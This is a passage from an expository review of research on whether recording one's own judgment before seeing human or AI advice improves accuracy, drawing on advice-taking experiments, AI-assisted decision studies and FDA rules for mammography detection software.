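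Breast screening offers a closer test, because British clinics already have two people read each mammogram and settle disagreements by arbitration. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, took the past scans of 50,000 women, replaced the second reader's decision with an AI's, and had 22 readers, working in pairs, arbitrate the cases that needed it. The AI arrangement found 49.2% of cancers, including those that emerged up to about three years later, compared with 48.0% for two human readers. It correctly cleared 96.8% of healthy women, compared with 96.5%. It halved the number of ordinary readings but required 53% more arbitrations. If an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading, total reading time would fall by about 40%.

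The arbitrators could see what the AI had marked, so their judgments were not independent of it. They rejected many of its false alarms, but they also overruled it on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. In 80 of these cases, the original screening had missed the cancer too. Some of the rejections were reasonable, since the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases where experts had recorded the cancer's location. In 24 of the other 48, it had marked the cancer correctly and nothing else.

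These decisions affected no patient's care, but in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a clinic used an AI on current patients. The clinic did not show the AI's results to the regular readers. If they decided against recalling a woman but the AI had flagged her scan, two or three senior readers reviewed it with the AI's markings visible. Even there, the judgments stayed separate only until they conflicted, and then people had to decide how much weight to give the AI's result.

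## Does recording an answer change anything beyond having one?

A doctor who has examined a feverish patient probably has a diagnosis in mind before anyone asks for it. If so, a form that makes her write down "influenza" may only reveal an opinion that would have shaped her use of the AI's advice anyway. But writing it down may also change her thinking, by turning a vague suspicion into a definite answer that she can then defend or check. Requiring her to record an answer can protect her from bad advice, or make her waste good advice, only if recording has some effect of its own. If it does, the standard experiment on advice, which asks for a first answer, alters the behaviour it measures.

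### An estimate nobody asked for

The effect of recording an answer is hard to test because the weight of advice can't be calculated for people who never gave a first estimate. *A Holistic Bayesian Approach to Addressing Measurement Reactivity* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2023) illustrates the difficulty with a forecast about the Mets, a baseball team.

Suppose a fan hears an advisor give the team a 10% chance of making the playoffs before anyone asks for her opinion, and then answers 25%. Her answer alone doesn't show how much the advice influenced her. If she would otherwise have said 75%, the advice moved her 50 points out of a possible 65, a weight of 0.77. If she would have said 30%, it moved her 5 points out of 20, a weight of 0.25. If she would have said 25% anyway, the advice had no effect.

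Researchers can still assign people to the two orders at random and compare their final answers, as Rader and colleagues did with ages and Koehler and Beauregard did with historical dates. This can show which group ends up closer to the advice or to the truth, but not whether more people adopted the advice outright or people generally moved a little further towards it.

When measuring something changes it, psychologists call the effect measurement reactivity. Himmelstein and Budescu cite research on suicide prevention in which people filled in a questionnaire about their attitudes before and after a programme. Scores rose even in the control group, which suggests that people learned something from the first questionnaire. When people answered only part of that questionnaire and the researchers estimated the rest statistically, the rise disappeared.

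Sniezek and Buckley (1995) introduced the judge-advisor system in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. They compared three procedures, and the judges who chose an answer before seeing the advice were the most accurate. Unlike the judges who saw the question and the advice together, these judges thought about the question without the advice in view and also committed themselves to an answer first. Either difference could explain their advantage. Later researchers mostly used only the procedure with a first answer.

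### Filling in the missing estimates

Himmelstein and Budescu treat the estimates that people never gave as missing data. Statisticians can fill in missing values if chance alone determines which ones are missing, which an experimenter can arrange. The pair showed people pictures of 40 recipes from the meal-kit company Blue Apron and asked how many calories each contained. One group of 196 gave a first estimate for every dish, saw the advice and answered again. A second group of 148 did this for some dishes and answered only after the advice for the others. A third group of 52 gave no first estimates, for comparison with the second.

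The first group's answers show how estimates for different dishes are related. Someone who guesses high for a curry may tend to guess high for a burger too, so the estimates a person in the second group recorded help to predict those she didn't. Each prediction is a range of plausible values, and the model includes that uncertainty in the weight of advice. Using predicted estimates makes it harder to identify people who ignored the advice. A person who records her first estimate and then ignores the advice gives the same number twice, but a final answer will never exactly match a predicted estimate. The model therefore treats people whose final answers are near their predicted estimates as having probably ignored the advice.

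Himmelstein and Budescu first tried the method on simulated judges, some of whom declined advice almost half the time and others only about 2.5% of the time. After they deleted some of the first estimates, the model still reliably recovered how the population of judges as a whole had used the advice.

Recording an estimate changed how real people used advice. *The Effect of Explicit Prior Judgment Elicitation on Belief Change*, a 2026 conference abstract by Himmelstein and Budescu, reports that people who hadn't recorded a calorie estimate were more willing to consider the advice and gave it more weight. Recording therefore seems to affect both stages of their dual-hurdle model, in which people decide whether to use advice and how far to move toward it. In their 2023 talk, they concluded that people do not anchor on an opinion unless someone asks them to state it.

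Their second experiment, on forecasting, had a different result. Without a recorded forecast, people showed what the abstract calls a latent confirmation bias, and their judgments became less accurate. Presumably, they favoured advice that agreed with the forecast they had in mind. Himmelstein's dissertation, *Measuring Persuasion Without Measuring a Prior Belief* (2023), describes what appears to be the same experiment, in which people predicted baseball games. It reports that recording a forecast clearly mattered, but that an existing model of how people use advice fitted the results poorly. The confirmation bias explanation therefore seems to have come after the data, and it needs a new test. The abstract also gives no effect sizes, so for now we know the direction of the effects in these experiments but not their size.

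The predicted estimate is what a person would have written if asked, but she may never have had that number in mind. Someone who knows little about calories may not think of any number until she reads the advice. A high weight on the advice then means that she never formed her own opinion, not that she gave one up. This distinction may not matter much to anyone deciding whether to require a first answer, because the requirement would have led her to form an opinion and made the advice less influential.

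In the calculation from Koehler and Beauregard's dates, which used a rougher version of the same logic, the advice also had more influence when it came first.

### What an interim decision does to later evidence

Perception experiments can better isolate the effect of deciding, because everyone sees the same kind of evidence in the same order. In *Decisions reduce sensitivity to subsequent information*, Bronfman and colleagues (2015) asked people to estimate the average of each series of 16 numbers between 10 and 90. After the first eight numbers, a cue told participants either to decide whether the average so far was above or below 50, or just to press the space bar. They then saw the other eight numbers and estimated the average of all 16. Participants couldn't know which cue was coming, so they had no reason to treat the first eight numbers differently.

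People who had made the interim decision gave worse estimates of the overall average. In a second experiment, with visual evidence, deciding made people less likely to revise their decision later. The team's modelling suggests that people who had decided became less sensitive to later evidence. A simpler explanation, that they had a fixed bias towards their choice, fitted the data less well.

*Choices change the temporal weighting of decision evidence* (Talluri, Urai and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed data from 20 of these participants and added a task in which ten people each did thousands of trials. They watched two bursts of moving dots and estimated the dots' average direction across both. Between the bursts, they either reported whether the first had moved clockwise or anticlockwise of a reference line, or pressed a button that meant nothing. The pause lasted two seconds in both cases.

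In both tasks, people who made an interim decision gave more weight to the first half of the evidence, and less to the second half, than people who only pressed a button. The two weights added up to about the same total either way.

A reversal of this kind need not make anyone less accurate. Suppose the first eight numbers average 46 and the second eight 60, so the right answer is 53. Someone who weights the halves 45% and 55% answers 53.7, and someone who weights them 55% and 45% answers 52.3. Both miss by 0.7. Similarly, Talluri and colleagues found that estimates tracked the true average about equally well with and without a decision, with slopes differing by only 0.03 in the dots task and 0.01 in the numbers task. This doesn't directly contradict Bronfman and colleagues, since two groups' estimates can track the true average equally well while one group misses it by more. But it suggests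 that deciding reduces accuracy only modestly.

*Confirmation Bias through Selective Overweighting of Choice-Consistent Evidence* (Talluri, Urai and colleagues, 2018) is an earlier analysis of the two tasks that covered only the trials with an interim decision. It found that people gave later evidence more weight when it agreed with their decision than when it contradicted it. The bias followed what people had decided more closely than what they had seen, and the two differed when decisions were wrong, which was about a fifth of the time with the dots and a third of the time with the numbers. The dots result again rests on ten people, after the team excluded two who didn't finish and four whose estimates barely followed the dots. Without trials where people didn't decide, the analysis can't show that stating the decision caused the bias, because someone who silently leans towards "clockwise"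 may favour clockwise evidence too.

The 2021 comparison also shows only that deciding differs from not deciding, because participants who pressed a meaningless button may never have asked themselves which way the dots were going. In *Intermediate Judgments Inhibit Belief Updating*, Yearsley and Pothos (2016) likewise conclude that judging partway through makes people update their beliefs less. These studies support the critics' claim that reaching a conclusion early makes people less responsive to what follows, but they don't separate conclusions people record from those they keep to themselves.

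The line-matching experiment of 1955 better separates recording an answer from having one. The students could all see which line matched, but those who wrote their answers down gave in to the majority less often, especially if they wrote on paper rather than an erasable pad. The writing surface should have made no difference if writing only revealed an opinion the students already had. Recording can therefore matter in itself, at least when other people are pressing someone to deny what she sees.

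Who chooses the later evidence may also matter. In *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs*, people who had made a choice in a perceptual task then gathered more information about the option they had chosen, especially if they felt confident. They tended to keep their choice even when it was wrong. The effect disappeared when the experimenter controlled what they saw. Talluri and colleagues controlled the evidence completely and still found a bias, so the two results are hard to reconcile fully. But a doctor who writes "influenza" and then examines the patient again chooses where to look, so a bias has more ways to affect the result than it does with a fixed display of dots.

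### The same error with and without a first estimate

In their second calorie study, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel tested whether people discount advice only when they have recorded their own estimate, or whether having one in mind is enough. If people form estimates only when asked, students who know the food but record nothing should use advice as well as blindfolded students do. They used it less well, and their average error was almost exactly the same as that of the students in Study 1 who had recorded an estimate. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel conclude that people silently form an estimate and favour advice close to it.

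By a rough correction, the students who recorded an estimate (Study 1) and those who didn't (Study 2) ended about equally far from the advice. Without the correction, those who recorded one seem closer, because their final answers were on average 53.8 calories from the average of the six listed estimates, compared with 69.4 in Study 2. But in Study 1 one of the six was the student's own, which pulled the average towards her. Students in Study 1 moved about 27 calories from their first estimates. They therefore ended about 70 calories from the average of the other five estimates if all of that movement was towards the advisors, and about 65 if none of it was.

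However, the match does not rule out a sizeable effect of recording. It comes from separate studies of 34 and 45 students who knew the food, with no random assignment between them. Judging by the published test statistics, the true difference in error could be about 8 calories in either direction, nearly as large as the 10-calorie advantage of the blindfold.

Students in Study 2 also saw six advisors instead of five. A sixth estimate lowers the error of a plain average from 58.8 calories to 55.2. It should have helped these students by less than that, because they used little of the information in the estimates. But they were no more accurate than the students in Study 1, so recording an answer may have reduced the error in Study 1 by a calorie or two.

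### Why the results conflict

The experiments on advice compare people who answered first with people who saw the question but gave no answer before the advice. Their results for the second group conflict.

| Experiment | Task | People who did not answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Sniezek and Buckley | Two-option questions | Were less accurate |
| Rader and colleagues | Ages from photographs | Landed near typical advice less often and were less accurate |
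| Koehler and Beauregard | Dates of historical events | Ended closer to the advice |
| Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel | Calories in named foods | Were about equally accurate |
| Himmelstein and Budescu | Calories in pictured dishes | Gave the advice more weight |
| Himmelstein and Budescu | Forecasts | Were less accurate |

The number of advisors can't explain most of these differences. Rader and colleagues and Koehler and Beauregard both gave people a single piece of advice, but skipping the first answer moved people away from the advice in the first study and closer to it in the second. Having several advisors might explain why Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel found no difference. A student who silently thinks "100" and then sees six numbers can usually find one that supports her, so she can keep her opinion even if she hasn't written it down. A single piece of advice is less likely to support her.

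The timing of the advice explains somewhat more. Participants in the age studies read the suggestion before they saw the photograph. Koehler and Beauregard's students and those in Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel's Study 2 saw the question and the advice together. But Rader and colleagues also found the push-away effect in classic anchoring tasks, where people know what they are estimating when they see the number, so the unusual order of the age studies can't be the only cause.

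The distance between the advice and what people would have said on their own better explains the opposite effects. Both effects appear in the age studies, where people who saw the advice first moved away from typical advice but stayed too close to extreme advice. If this explanation is right, Koehler and Beauregard's students behaved like the participants who received extreme advice because a date from a single student was often far from what they would have said themselves.

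The choice of measure adds to the confusion, because fewer answers near the advice doesn't necessarily mean people gave it less weight. Suppose the advice is 41 years and three people would have guessed 31, 41 and 51 on their own. If they answer first and those who disagree move a fifth of the way, they finish at 33, 41 and 49. If they see the advice first, they might finish at 36, 44 and 46. One of the three lands on the advice in the first case and none in the second, but the average distance from the advice is smaller in the second, at 4.3 years instead of 5.3. The push-away effect and a higher average weight can therefore occur together.

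This can't fully reconcile the age studies with the calorie experiment, because the advice-first participants in the age studies were also less accurate. Himmelstein and Budescu suggest that the results also differed because people trusted their own knowledge more when judging ages than when judging calories. Most people have looked at faces all their lives but have seldom counted the calories in a recipe. Someone who feels knowledgeable forms an opinion without being asked, and may find reasons to move away from advice or to favour advice that agrees with her. If she feels ignorant, she may start from the advice unless she has to give her own estimate first.

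That fits most of the table. Skipping the first answer made people rely more on the advice for calories and historical dates, which few people know well. It made them less accurate for ages and baseball games, where many people believe they can judge for themselves. But the explanation came after the results, and testing it would require varying how much people think they know within a single experiment. If it is right, requiring a written answer would have opposite effects on an experienced doctor and a new student. The doctor already has a diagnosis, and writing it down might keep her from reinterpreting the AI's answer to fit it. The student might otherwise have relied on the AI, but having to write an answer would give her a guess to hold on to.

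None of the experiments in the table found that recording an answer made people less accurate when they could see the question anyway. This weakens the case against judging first, because the blindfolded students gained from not knowing the food, and a hospital can't hide the patient from the doctor. The critics' strongest result on choices comes from the experiment with candidates for a professorship, which doesn't isolate the effect of recording an answer either. The people who stated a preference had also read a misleading list of facts on its own, while the others read all the lists together.

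To separate the effect of recording an answer from the effect of having one, an experimenter would have to show everyone the same question, give them the same time to think, ask only half of them to write an answer, and then show everyone advice that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The 1955 experiment came close, but its majority was wrong whenever it disagreed with what a student could see.

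## Does judging first improve accuracy when the advice comes from AI?

Researchers who study AI advice can come closer to that experiment, because they decide beforehand which of the AI's answers will be wrong. They mostly recruit members of the public online and fix the advice in advance, so the AI can't adapt to a person's first answer as a chatbot might. In studies that varied the order, people who judged first were usually about as accurate, on average, as people who saw the advice straight away. But judging first helped on some questions and hurt on others, and the balance depends largely on how good the AI is.

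### When resistance pays

If judging first only makes people resist right and wrong advice equally, it improves accuracy for people who are usually right when they disagree with the AI and reduces it for people who are usually wrong. The table shows how this depends on the accuracy of the person and the AI, in two examples with yes-or-no questions where the person's errors are unrelated to the AI's.

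| Out of 100 questions | Doctor right 70%, AI 90% | Doctor right 80%, AI 60% |
|---|---|---|
| They disagree | 34 | 44 |
| They disagree and the AI is right | 27 | 12 |
| They disagree and the doctor is right | 7 | 32 |
| Effect of accepting the AI's answer 20 points more often | +4 | −4 |

In the first example, the AI is right in 79% of the disagreements. If the doctor accepts its answer 20 percentage points more often, she gains 5.4 right answers and loses 1.4. A procedure that makes her accept its answer 20 points less often costs her the same 4 points. In the second example, she is the better judge, and the same extra resistance gains her 4 points. In general,

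change in accuracy = change in acceptance × (AI's accuracy − person's accuracy)

This holds even when the errors are related, because the questions that both get right count equally towards each party's accuracy and cancel out.

Judging first can do better than this if it leads people to reject a larger share of the wrong advice than of the right advice. With the more accurate AI, the difference has to be large, because the AI is right in 27 disagreements with the doctor for every 7 in which it is wrong. For each point by which judging first lowers her acceptance of right advice, it must lower her acceptance of wrong advice by almost four points just to keep her accuracy the same. With the less accurate AI, less than half a point is enough.

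It is harder to be selective about advice when the person and the AI tend to make the same mistakes. If the doctor also gets wrong every question that the 90% AI gets wrong, they disagree on only 20 questions, and the AI is right on all of them, so she is wrong whenever she rejects its advice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It defines the benefit of AI advice as what the AI's information adds to the person's own, minus a penalty for using it badly. When the two have much the same information, the penalty is so large that the best arrangement is always the person alone or the AI alone.

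People who see the advice first give no answer before it, so the best way to compare the two orders is by each group's accuracy when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

### Making people think before they see the answer

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals. Participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Otherwise, it suggested replacing the ingredient that ranked second for carbohydrates, which in these meals was always low in carbohydrates.

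Buçinca and colleagues showed some participants the AI's suggestion and its explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think, called cognitive forcing functions. In one, people answered first and could then update their answer. In another, they had to click a button to see the suggestion, and in the third they had to wait 30 seconds for it. The researchers found no significant differences among the three designs and report them together, so their results are only indirect evidence about answering first.

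| Picked the right ingredient to replace | No AI | AI shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right (calculated from the other rows) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs cut the share of people who picked its wrong ingredient from 64% to 48%. Agreement fell by only about 5 points when the AI was right, so people resisted its advice more overall, but especially when it was wrong. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, however, so the gains and losses in accuracy almost cancelled out. Accuracy also changed little on the full task, which required people to choose the best replacement as well. They got 35% right when they saw the AI's advice immediately and 33% with a forcing design.

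On the questions that the AI got wrong, people with no AI scored 49% and people with a forcing design scored 27%. If those who answered first were typical of the forcing group, many of them must have chosen the right ingredient at first and then changed their answer.

### Keeping a right answer after seeing a wrong one

Green and Chen (2019) asked people to estimate how likely defendants were to miss their court date or be arrested before trial. Participants were most accurate when they gave an estimate before seeing an algorithm's and could then revise it. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) partly followed up this work in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*.

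Agudo and colleagues modelled their procedure on RisCanvi, a system that rates how likely prisoners in Catalonia are to reoffend. Officials reportedly disagree with it only 3.2% of the time. In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain read seven witness statements about each of three defendants and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. The statements all pointed the same way. A fictitious AI agreed with the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

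Everyone answered twice. The judge-first group rated the defendant without help, then saw the AI's rating and confirmed or changed it. The advice-first group first confirmed or changed the AI's rating, then gave a final rating after the AI's rating was no longer on the screen.

| Accurate in the case where the AI was wrong | Judge-first | Advice-first |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 66.2% (AI not yet seen) | 34.2% (AI on screen) |
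| Final answer | 43.2% (AI on screen) | 36.8% (AI seen earlier) |

The researchers emphasise that 66.2% of people were accurate before seeing the AI's rating, compared with 36.8% of people who had seen it. This gap shows that wrong advice does harm, but not that judging first protects anyone, because the advice can't have influenced an answer given before it arrived. Once both groups had seen the AI's rating, 43.2% of the judge-first group and 34.2% of the advice-first group were accurate, a difference that could easily be chance. At least 17 of the 49 people who had judged the case correctly on their own gave up their answer after seeing the rating.

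Only 10 of the 74 people who judged first accepted the AI's rating, as did 15 of the 76 who saw it first. Most of the others who answered incorrectly chose "medium", including 32 of the judge-first group. They treated the AI as a second opinion and compromised, as people often do with human advice. Because the evidence was clear, a compromise on the three-point scale counted as an error.

The second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, used more obvious evidence and a scale from 0 to 100. When the AI was wrong and the evidence pointed to innocence, people who had not yet seen its rating put the probability of guilt at 18 on average, while those who had seen it said 28. When the evidence pointed to guilt, the averages were 80 and 71. The judge-first group again lost this advantage after seeing the AI's rating. In the end, 31.3% of them handled all three wrong ratings correctly, compared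 with 29.5% of the advice-first group.

The results for correct advice are less informative. In the first experiment, 63.2% of the advice-first group rated both of the other defendants accurately after seeing the AI's advice, compared with 35.1% of the judge-first group before seeing it. Correct advice therefore helped, but this comparison doesn't show whether people who had already answered would have used it. In the second experiment, correct advice made no reliable difference to these judgments, perhaps because the cases were so easy.

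Agudo and colleagues still favour having the person judge first and the AI give a second opinion, but they want a third party to settle disagreements. This resembles the tie-break procedure that Berger and colleagues tested, and it doesn't rely on the first person to keep a correct answer when the AI disagrees.

### Advice only after a disagreement

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative recent test. In three preregistered experiments, participants decided whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from a real face-recognition model that was right on 92.5% of the pairs. The researchers told participants that the model could be wrong, but not how often. The best-performing tenth of participants earned a bonus.

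Only the last experiment, with 86 people, required a first answer. Each person judged 40 pairs without AI, 40 with the AI's verdict next to the photographs, and 40 by answering before any AI verdict appeared. In this third set, the AI's verdict appeared only if it contradicted the person's answer, and the person then decided again. The accuracy figures below are calculated from the reported error rates.

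| Accuracy of final answers | AI shown with the photographs | Answer first, AI shown if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 92.3% | 93.2% |
| AI right | 94.0% | 95.7% |
| AI wrong | 72% | 62% |

Both methods beat working without AI, and the overall difference between them was not significant. People who answered first made better use of correct advice but were hurt more by wrong advice, the reverse of what both sides of the debate expect.

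Kokje and colleagues conclude that answering first can reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. They base this partly on how often people agreed with the advice they saw. People who answered first saw only advice that contradicted them, while the others also saw advice that matched what they would have said anyway, so the others were bound to agree more often. Kokje and colleagues acknowledge that the result reverses when they include the pairs on which the first answer matched the AI's.

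The paper attributes the answer-first method's lower accuracy on the AI's errors to people who made the same mistake as the AI and so received no warning. The method does better when those cases are left out. But people who saw the AI straight away would presumably have made many of the same mistakes without it, and those cases can't be identified and removed, so it is fairer to keep every case in. On the pairs that the AI got wrong, 74% of first answers were right, and wrong advice reduced this to 62%. People who saw the AI's verdict with the photographs scored 72% on such pairs, so it seems to have misled them less. Perhaps a verdict is more persuasive when it appears only if it contradicts someone than when it is always there. Each person judged only three pairs that the AI got wrong under each method, so these percentages are rough.

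The people who answered first were also fairly selective. Their first answers were right 88.3% of the time, and they disagreed with the AI on about 15% of the pairs. When they disagreed, they switched to the AI's answer 59% of the time if it was right and 16% of the time if it was wrong. These rates give about 1.2 on Berger and colleagues' discrimination measure, compared with 0.43 for the average rates in their ten datasets. Switching this selectively brought people's accuracy slightly above the AI's 92.5%, whereas always deferring would only have matched it. But there are no first answers from the people who saw the AI straight away, so nobody can tell whether answering first made people more selective or whether mistakes are just easy to spot on this task.

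People were more confident when they rejected wrong advice than when they accepted right advice. Those who changed a wrong answer to a right one were no more confident in their final answer than people who ended up wrong. A doctor who correctly switches from "influenza" to the AI's "dengue" may therefore still treat dengue with some hesitation.

The two earlier experiments delayed the help without requiring an answer first. In one, 80 people could ask for the AI's verdict and did so on 26.5% of the face pairs. They were slightly less accurate than usual when the AI was right, mainly because they hadn't asked for its verdict, but their overall accuracy didn't differ significantly. In the other, 77 people always saw the verdict but had to ask for the AI's similarity score for the two faces. They asked for it on 12.6% of the pairs, apparently when they already doubted the verdict, and they still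 doubted it after seeing the score, even when the verdict was right.

### How often the experimenter makes the AI wrong

Participants' overall accuracy in an experiment depends partly on how many errors the researchers give the AI, because doubting the AI helps more when it is wrong more often. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, a third of the criminal cases and 7.5% of the faces. Collins describes another study whose designers reversed eight of the AI's predictions, leaving it right only 58% of the time.

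Readers can partly correct for this by applying the separate results for right and wrong advice to an AI with a different accuracy. If the people judging meals had behaved the same way with an AI that was right half the time, the forcing designs would have raised their accuracy from 40% to 47%. With an AI as accurate as the face-recognition model, the designs would have lowered it from 67% to 64%. They would have made no difference with an AI that was right about 79% of the time. For the faces, the same calculation puts the break-even point at about 85%, but answering first would help with a more accurate AI and hurt with a less accurate one.

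These break-even points are only rough, because people wouldn't behave in exactly the same way with a more or less accurate AI. Kokje and colleagues cite earlier research on face matching in which people relied more on better systems, even when nobody told them how accurate the systems were. *Anchor-In-The-Loop* (Suffel, 2026) describes a laboratory experiment that could show how such learning interacts with who judges first. Participants make repeated forecasts in a task inspired by aviation, and the experiment varies whether the person or the AI goes first and whether the person is warned about the AI's accuracy. So far, Suffel has published the design but no results.

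### When the AI gives its reasons

Most chatbots give reasons for their answers. If Yaniv is right that people discount advice because they know only their own reasons, showing them an AI's reasoning should overcome some of the resistance that judging first creates. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) found that showing the reasoning does reduce resistance, including when people have good reason to resist (*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*).

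Their 752 participants played hiring managers. For each candidate, they decided whether to hire, saw the recommendation of an AI built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and decided again. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision, which gave them a reason to take the first one seriously. In the first 20 rounds, the person and the AI both had information about the candidate's education and experience. In the next 20, the person also had a score for personality fit, which counted more towards the right answer than either education or experience. The researchers told participants that the AI didn't have this score.

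| | No reasoning shown | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI, person knew more | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the extra information (points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

People used what they knew, but less fully when the AI explained its reasoning. One paragraph of reasoning had about as much effect as three. Chen and colleagues conclude that reasoning leads people to trust the AI too much and neglect their own knowledge. This effect may be smaller than it looks, because it is measured by how much accuracy rose from the first half of the experiment to the second. Reasoning also made people somewhat more accurate in the first half, when deferring to the AI was a good idea, and this left a smaller gain to the second half.

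Because everyone answered first, the experiment can't show whether answering first preserved some of this private knowledge. It does show that a considered, paid first decision isn't enough to protect it. A doctor could know that her patient has just returned from a region with dengue, and that the AI doesn't have this information, and still find its fluent argument for influenza more convincing than she should.

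People don't always read an AI's explanations closely. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), 283 participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. In 44.8% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on the explanation. The researchers hid an instruction in one explanation to test attention, and 87% of the participants shown that explanation missed the instruction. Even so, the participants, who had all judged first, raised their accuracy from 65.5% to 72.3%, close to the 73% they would have reached by copying the AI.

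Information about when to trust the AI may help more than an argument for its answer. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), 110 people answered first and then received advice from one of five AIs, and their accuracy rose from 55% to 73% on average. Four of the AIs were equally accurate, at 66%, but differed in how well their confidence indicated whether they were right. People advised by these four reached average accuracies between 67% and 78%, and did better when the AI's confidence was more informative. People also reached 78% with the fifth AI, although it was right only 55% of the time. The groups had different amounts of help in deciding when to trust the AI, but all of them judged first, so the order can't explain the differences in their final accuracy.

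### Seeing the evidence before the summary

People who judge first normally see the evidence before the AI's answer and also commit to a view. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied the order of evidence and AI summary separately from commitment. They showed 278 people Amazon product pages for items such as a camera and a dog leash. Participants all rated the product from its description. They then saw an AI summary of customer reviews and four of the reviews, in either order, and rated the product again after each. The researchers varied whether the summary and the reviews were favourable.

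On a five-point scale of attitude to the product, the AI summary moved ratings by about 0.9 points when people saw it before the reviews and 0.4 points when they saw it afterwards. Unfavourable summaries had the most influence. The team estimated that they lowered ratings by about 1.5 points when they came first and 0.6 when they came second, while favourable ones raised ratings by 0.3 and 0.2 points. The customers' reviews had about the same influence whether people saw them first or second.

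All participants rated the product before they saw the summary, but the summary still influenced them strongly when they read the reviews afterward. They had based their first rating only on the seller's description. This suggests that judging first offers little protection when the judgment rests on thin evidence, and that reading the reviews first offers more. The experiment measures influence, not accuracy, because there is no correct opinion of a dog leash. A summary of thousands of reviews might deserve more weight than four individual reviews.

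People were also poor at noticing this influence. They ranked the AI summary as more helpful than the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but it moved their ratings more than the reviews did in about 28%. An organisation that asks its staff whether AI advice sways them may therefore underestimate its influence.

### Effort, time and what users like

Users in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment gave the two approaches similar ratings on average. On a five-point scale, they rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64) but no more difficult (2.84 against 2.86). They were about as willing to use them often (3.62 against 3.78), and the small difference in trust could be chance. Buçinca and colleagues still warn that people like a design less when it does more to prevent overreliance. They base this more on the finding that participants who trusted and liked the system tended to do worse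 when the AI was wrong. That might be because designs that better prevent overreliance are less pleasant, but people who trust an AI may also follow it more, whatever the design.

Forcing designs may also help some people more than others. On questions the AI got wrong, people who enjoy effortful thinking got the whole task right 11% of the time with a forcing design and 2% without one. For people who enjoy it less, the figures were 6% and 3%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. On the simpler question of which ingredient to remove, both groups improved by similar amounts.

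Answering first adds a step to every decision, but it can save time later. Participants in Spillner and colleagues' study took about 46% less time over their final decision when the AI agreed with them than when it disagreed. Defenders of judging first would hope for this extra thought about disagreements, but slower decisions were less accurate overall. Final answers were right 75.1% of the time when they took less than two seconds and 66.8% of the time when they took more than 20 seconds, probably because people slow down on cases they find hard.

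Breaking the task into smaller judgments requires even more from the user. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) tested a workflow in which people made decisions at intermediate steps while working with an AI. The workflow's success depended on people making good decisions at those steps, and using it did not significantly affect their trust in the AI.

Asking for an independent judgment only when it is likely to matter takes less effort. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) models a flag that marks cases the AI may handle poorly. In the model, asking for independent work only on flagged cases is better than asking every time, because a blanket rule requires the effort before anyone knows whether the case needs it. The model assumes that the flag is free and appears before the person starts work. A hospital would have to build one, and if the flag missed an AI error,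 the doctor would get no prompt to think for herself about that case.

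## What happened when professionals had to judge first

Most people in the experiments on AI advice were members of the public doing an unfamiliar task. A radiologist may behave differently because she has read thousands of images, has her own routine and may see little reason to defer to software. She also has more to contribute when the AI is wrong. Requiring her to judge first could keep her expertise part of the decision, or it could make her more likely to ignore a good system when she is confident in her own view.

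### Computer-aided detection in mammography

One of the oldest judge-first rules for software dates from June 1998, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the ImageChecker, a system that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. According to the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* (1998), the system is meant to draw a radiologist's attention to these areas only after she has completed her initial reading. In a statement on the approval, the FDA (1998) said that the radiologist first examines the mammogram as usual, then switches on the system, looks at the areas it has marked, and checks those areas on the original mammogram for anything she missed.

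The ImageChecker's marks can direct a radiologist's attention to an overlooked area, but they are less useful for deciding whether an ambiguous area is cancer. The FDA estimated that American radiologists missed 20 cancers for every 80 they found through screening. They overlooked visible signs in about half of the missed cancers, and in the other half the signs looked benign. In the manufacturer's studies of more than 40,000 mammograms, the ImageChecker raised detection from about 80 cancers in 100 to almost 88. The FDA's statement gives no figure for false alarms, so it is unclear how many came with the extra detections.

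A radiologist who follows this procedure keeps everything she found on her own and uses the marks to add to it. But a doctor who has written "influenza" and then reads "dengue" can accept the AI's answer only by giving up her own. The ImageChecker's results are therefore a poor guide to what judging first does in diagnosis.

The FDA (2002) used almost the same wording when it approved another mammography system, the MammoReader. The FDA's later guidance, *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), first issued in 2012, covers two ways of using such software. It calls the older way "second reader" use. In the other, concurrent use, the radiologist can see the marks at any time while reading the image. Innolitics (2023) lists one product that the FDA cleared for concurrent use, a program that helps dentists find signs of disease around the roots of teeth.

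The FDA recommends different tests for second-reader and concurrent products. For a second-reader product, radiologists can read each image alone and then immediately read it again with the software's marks. For a concurrent product, they read the images with and without the marks in separate sessions, at least four weeks apart, so that they don't remember the cases. Both tests compare reading with the software to reading without it, so a manufacturer can show that its product helps without showing that the order it chose is better than the other.

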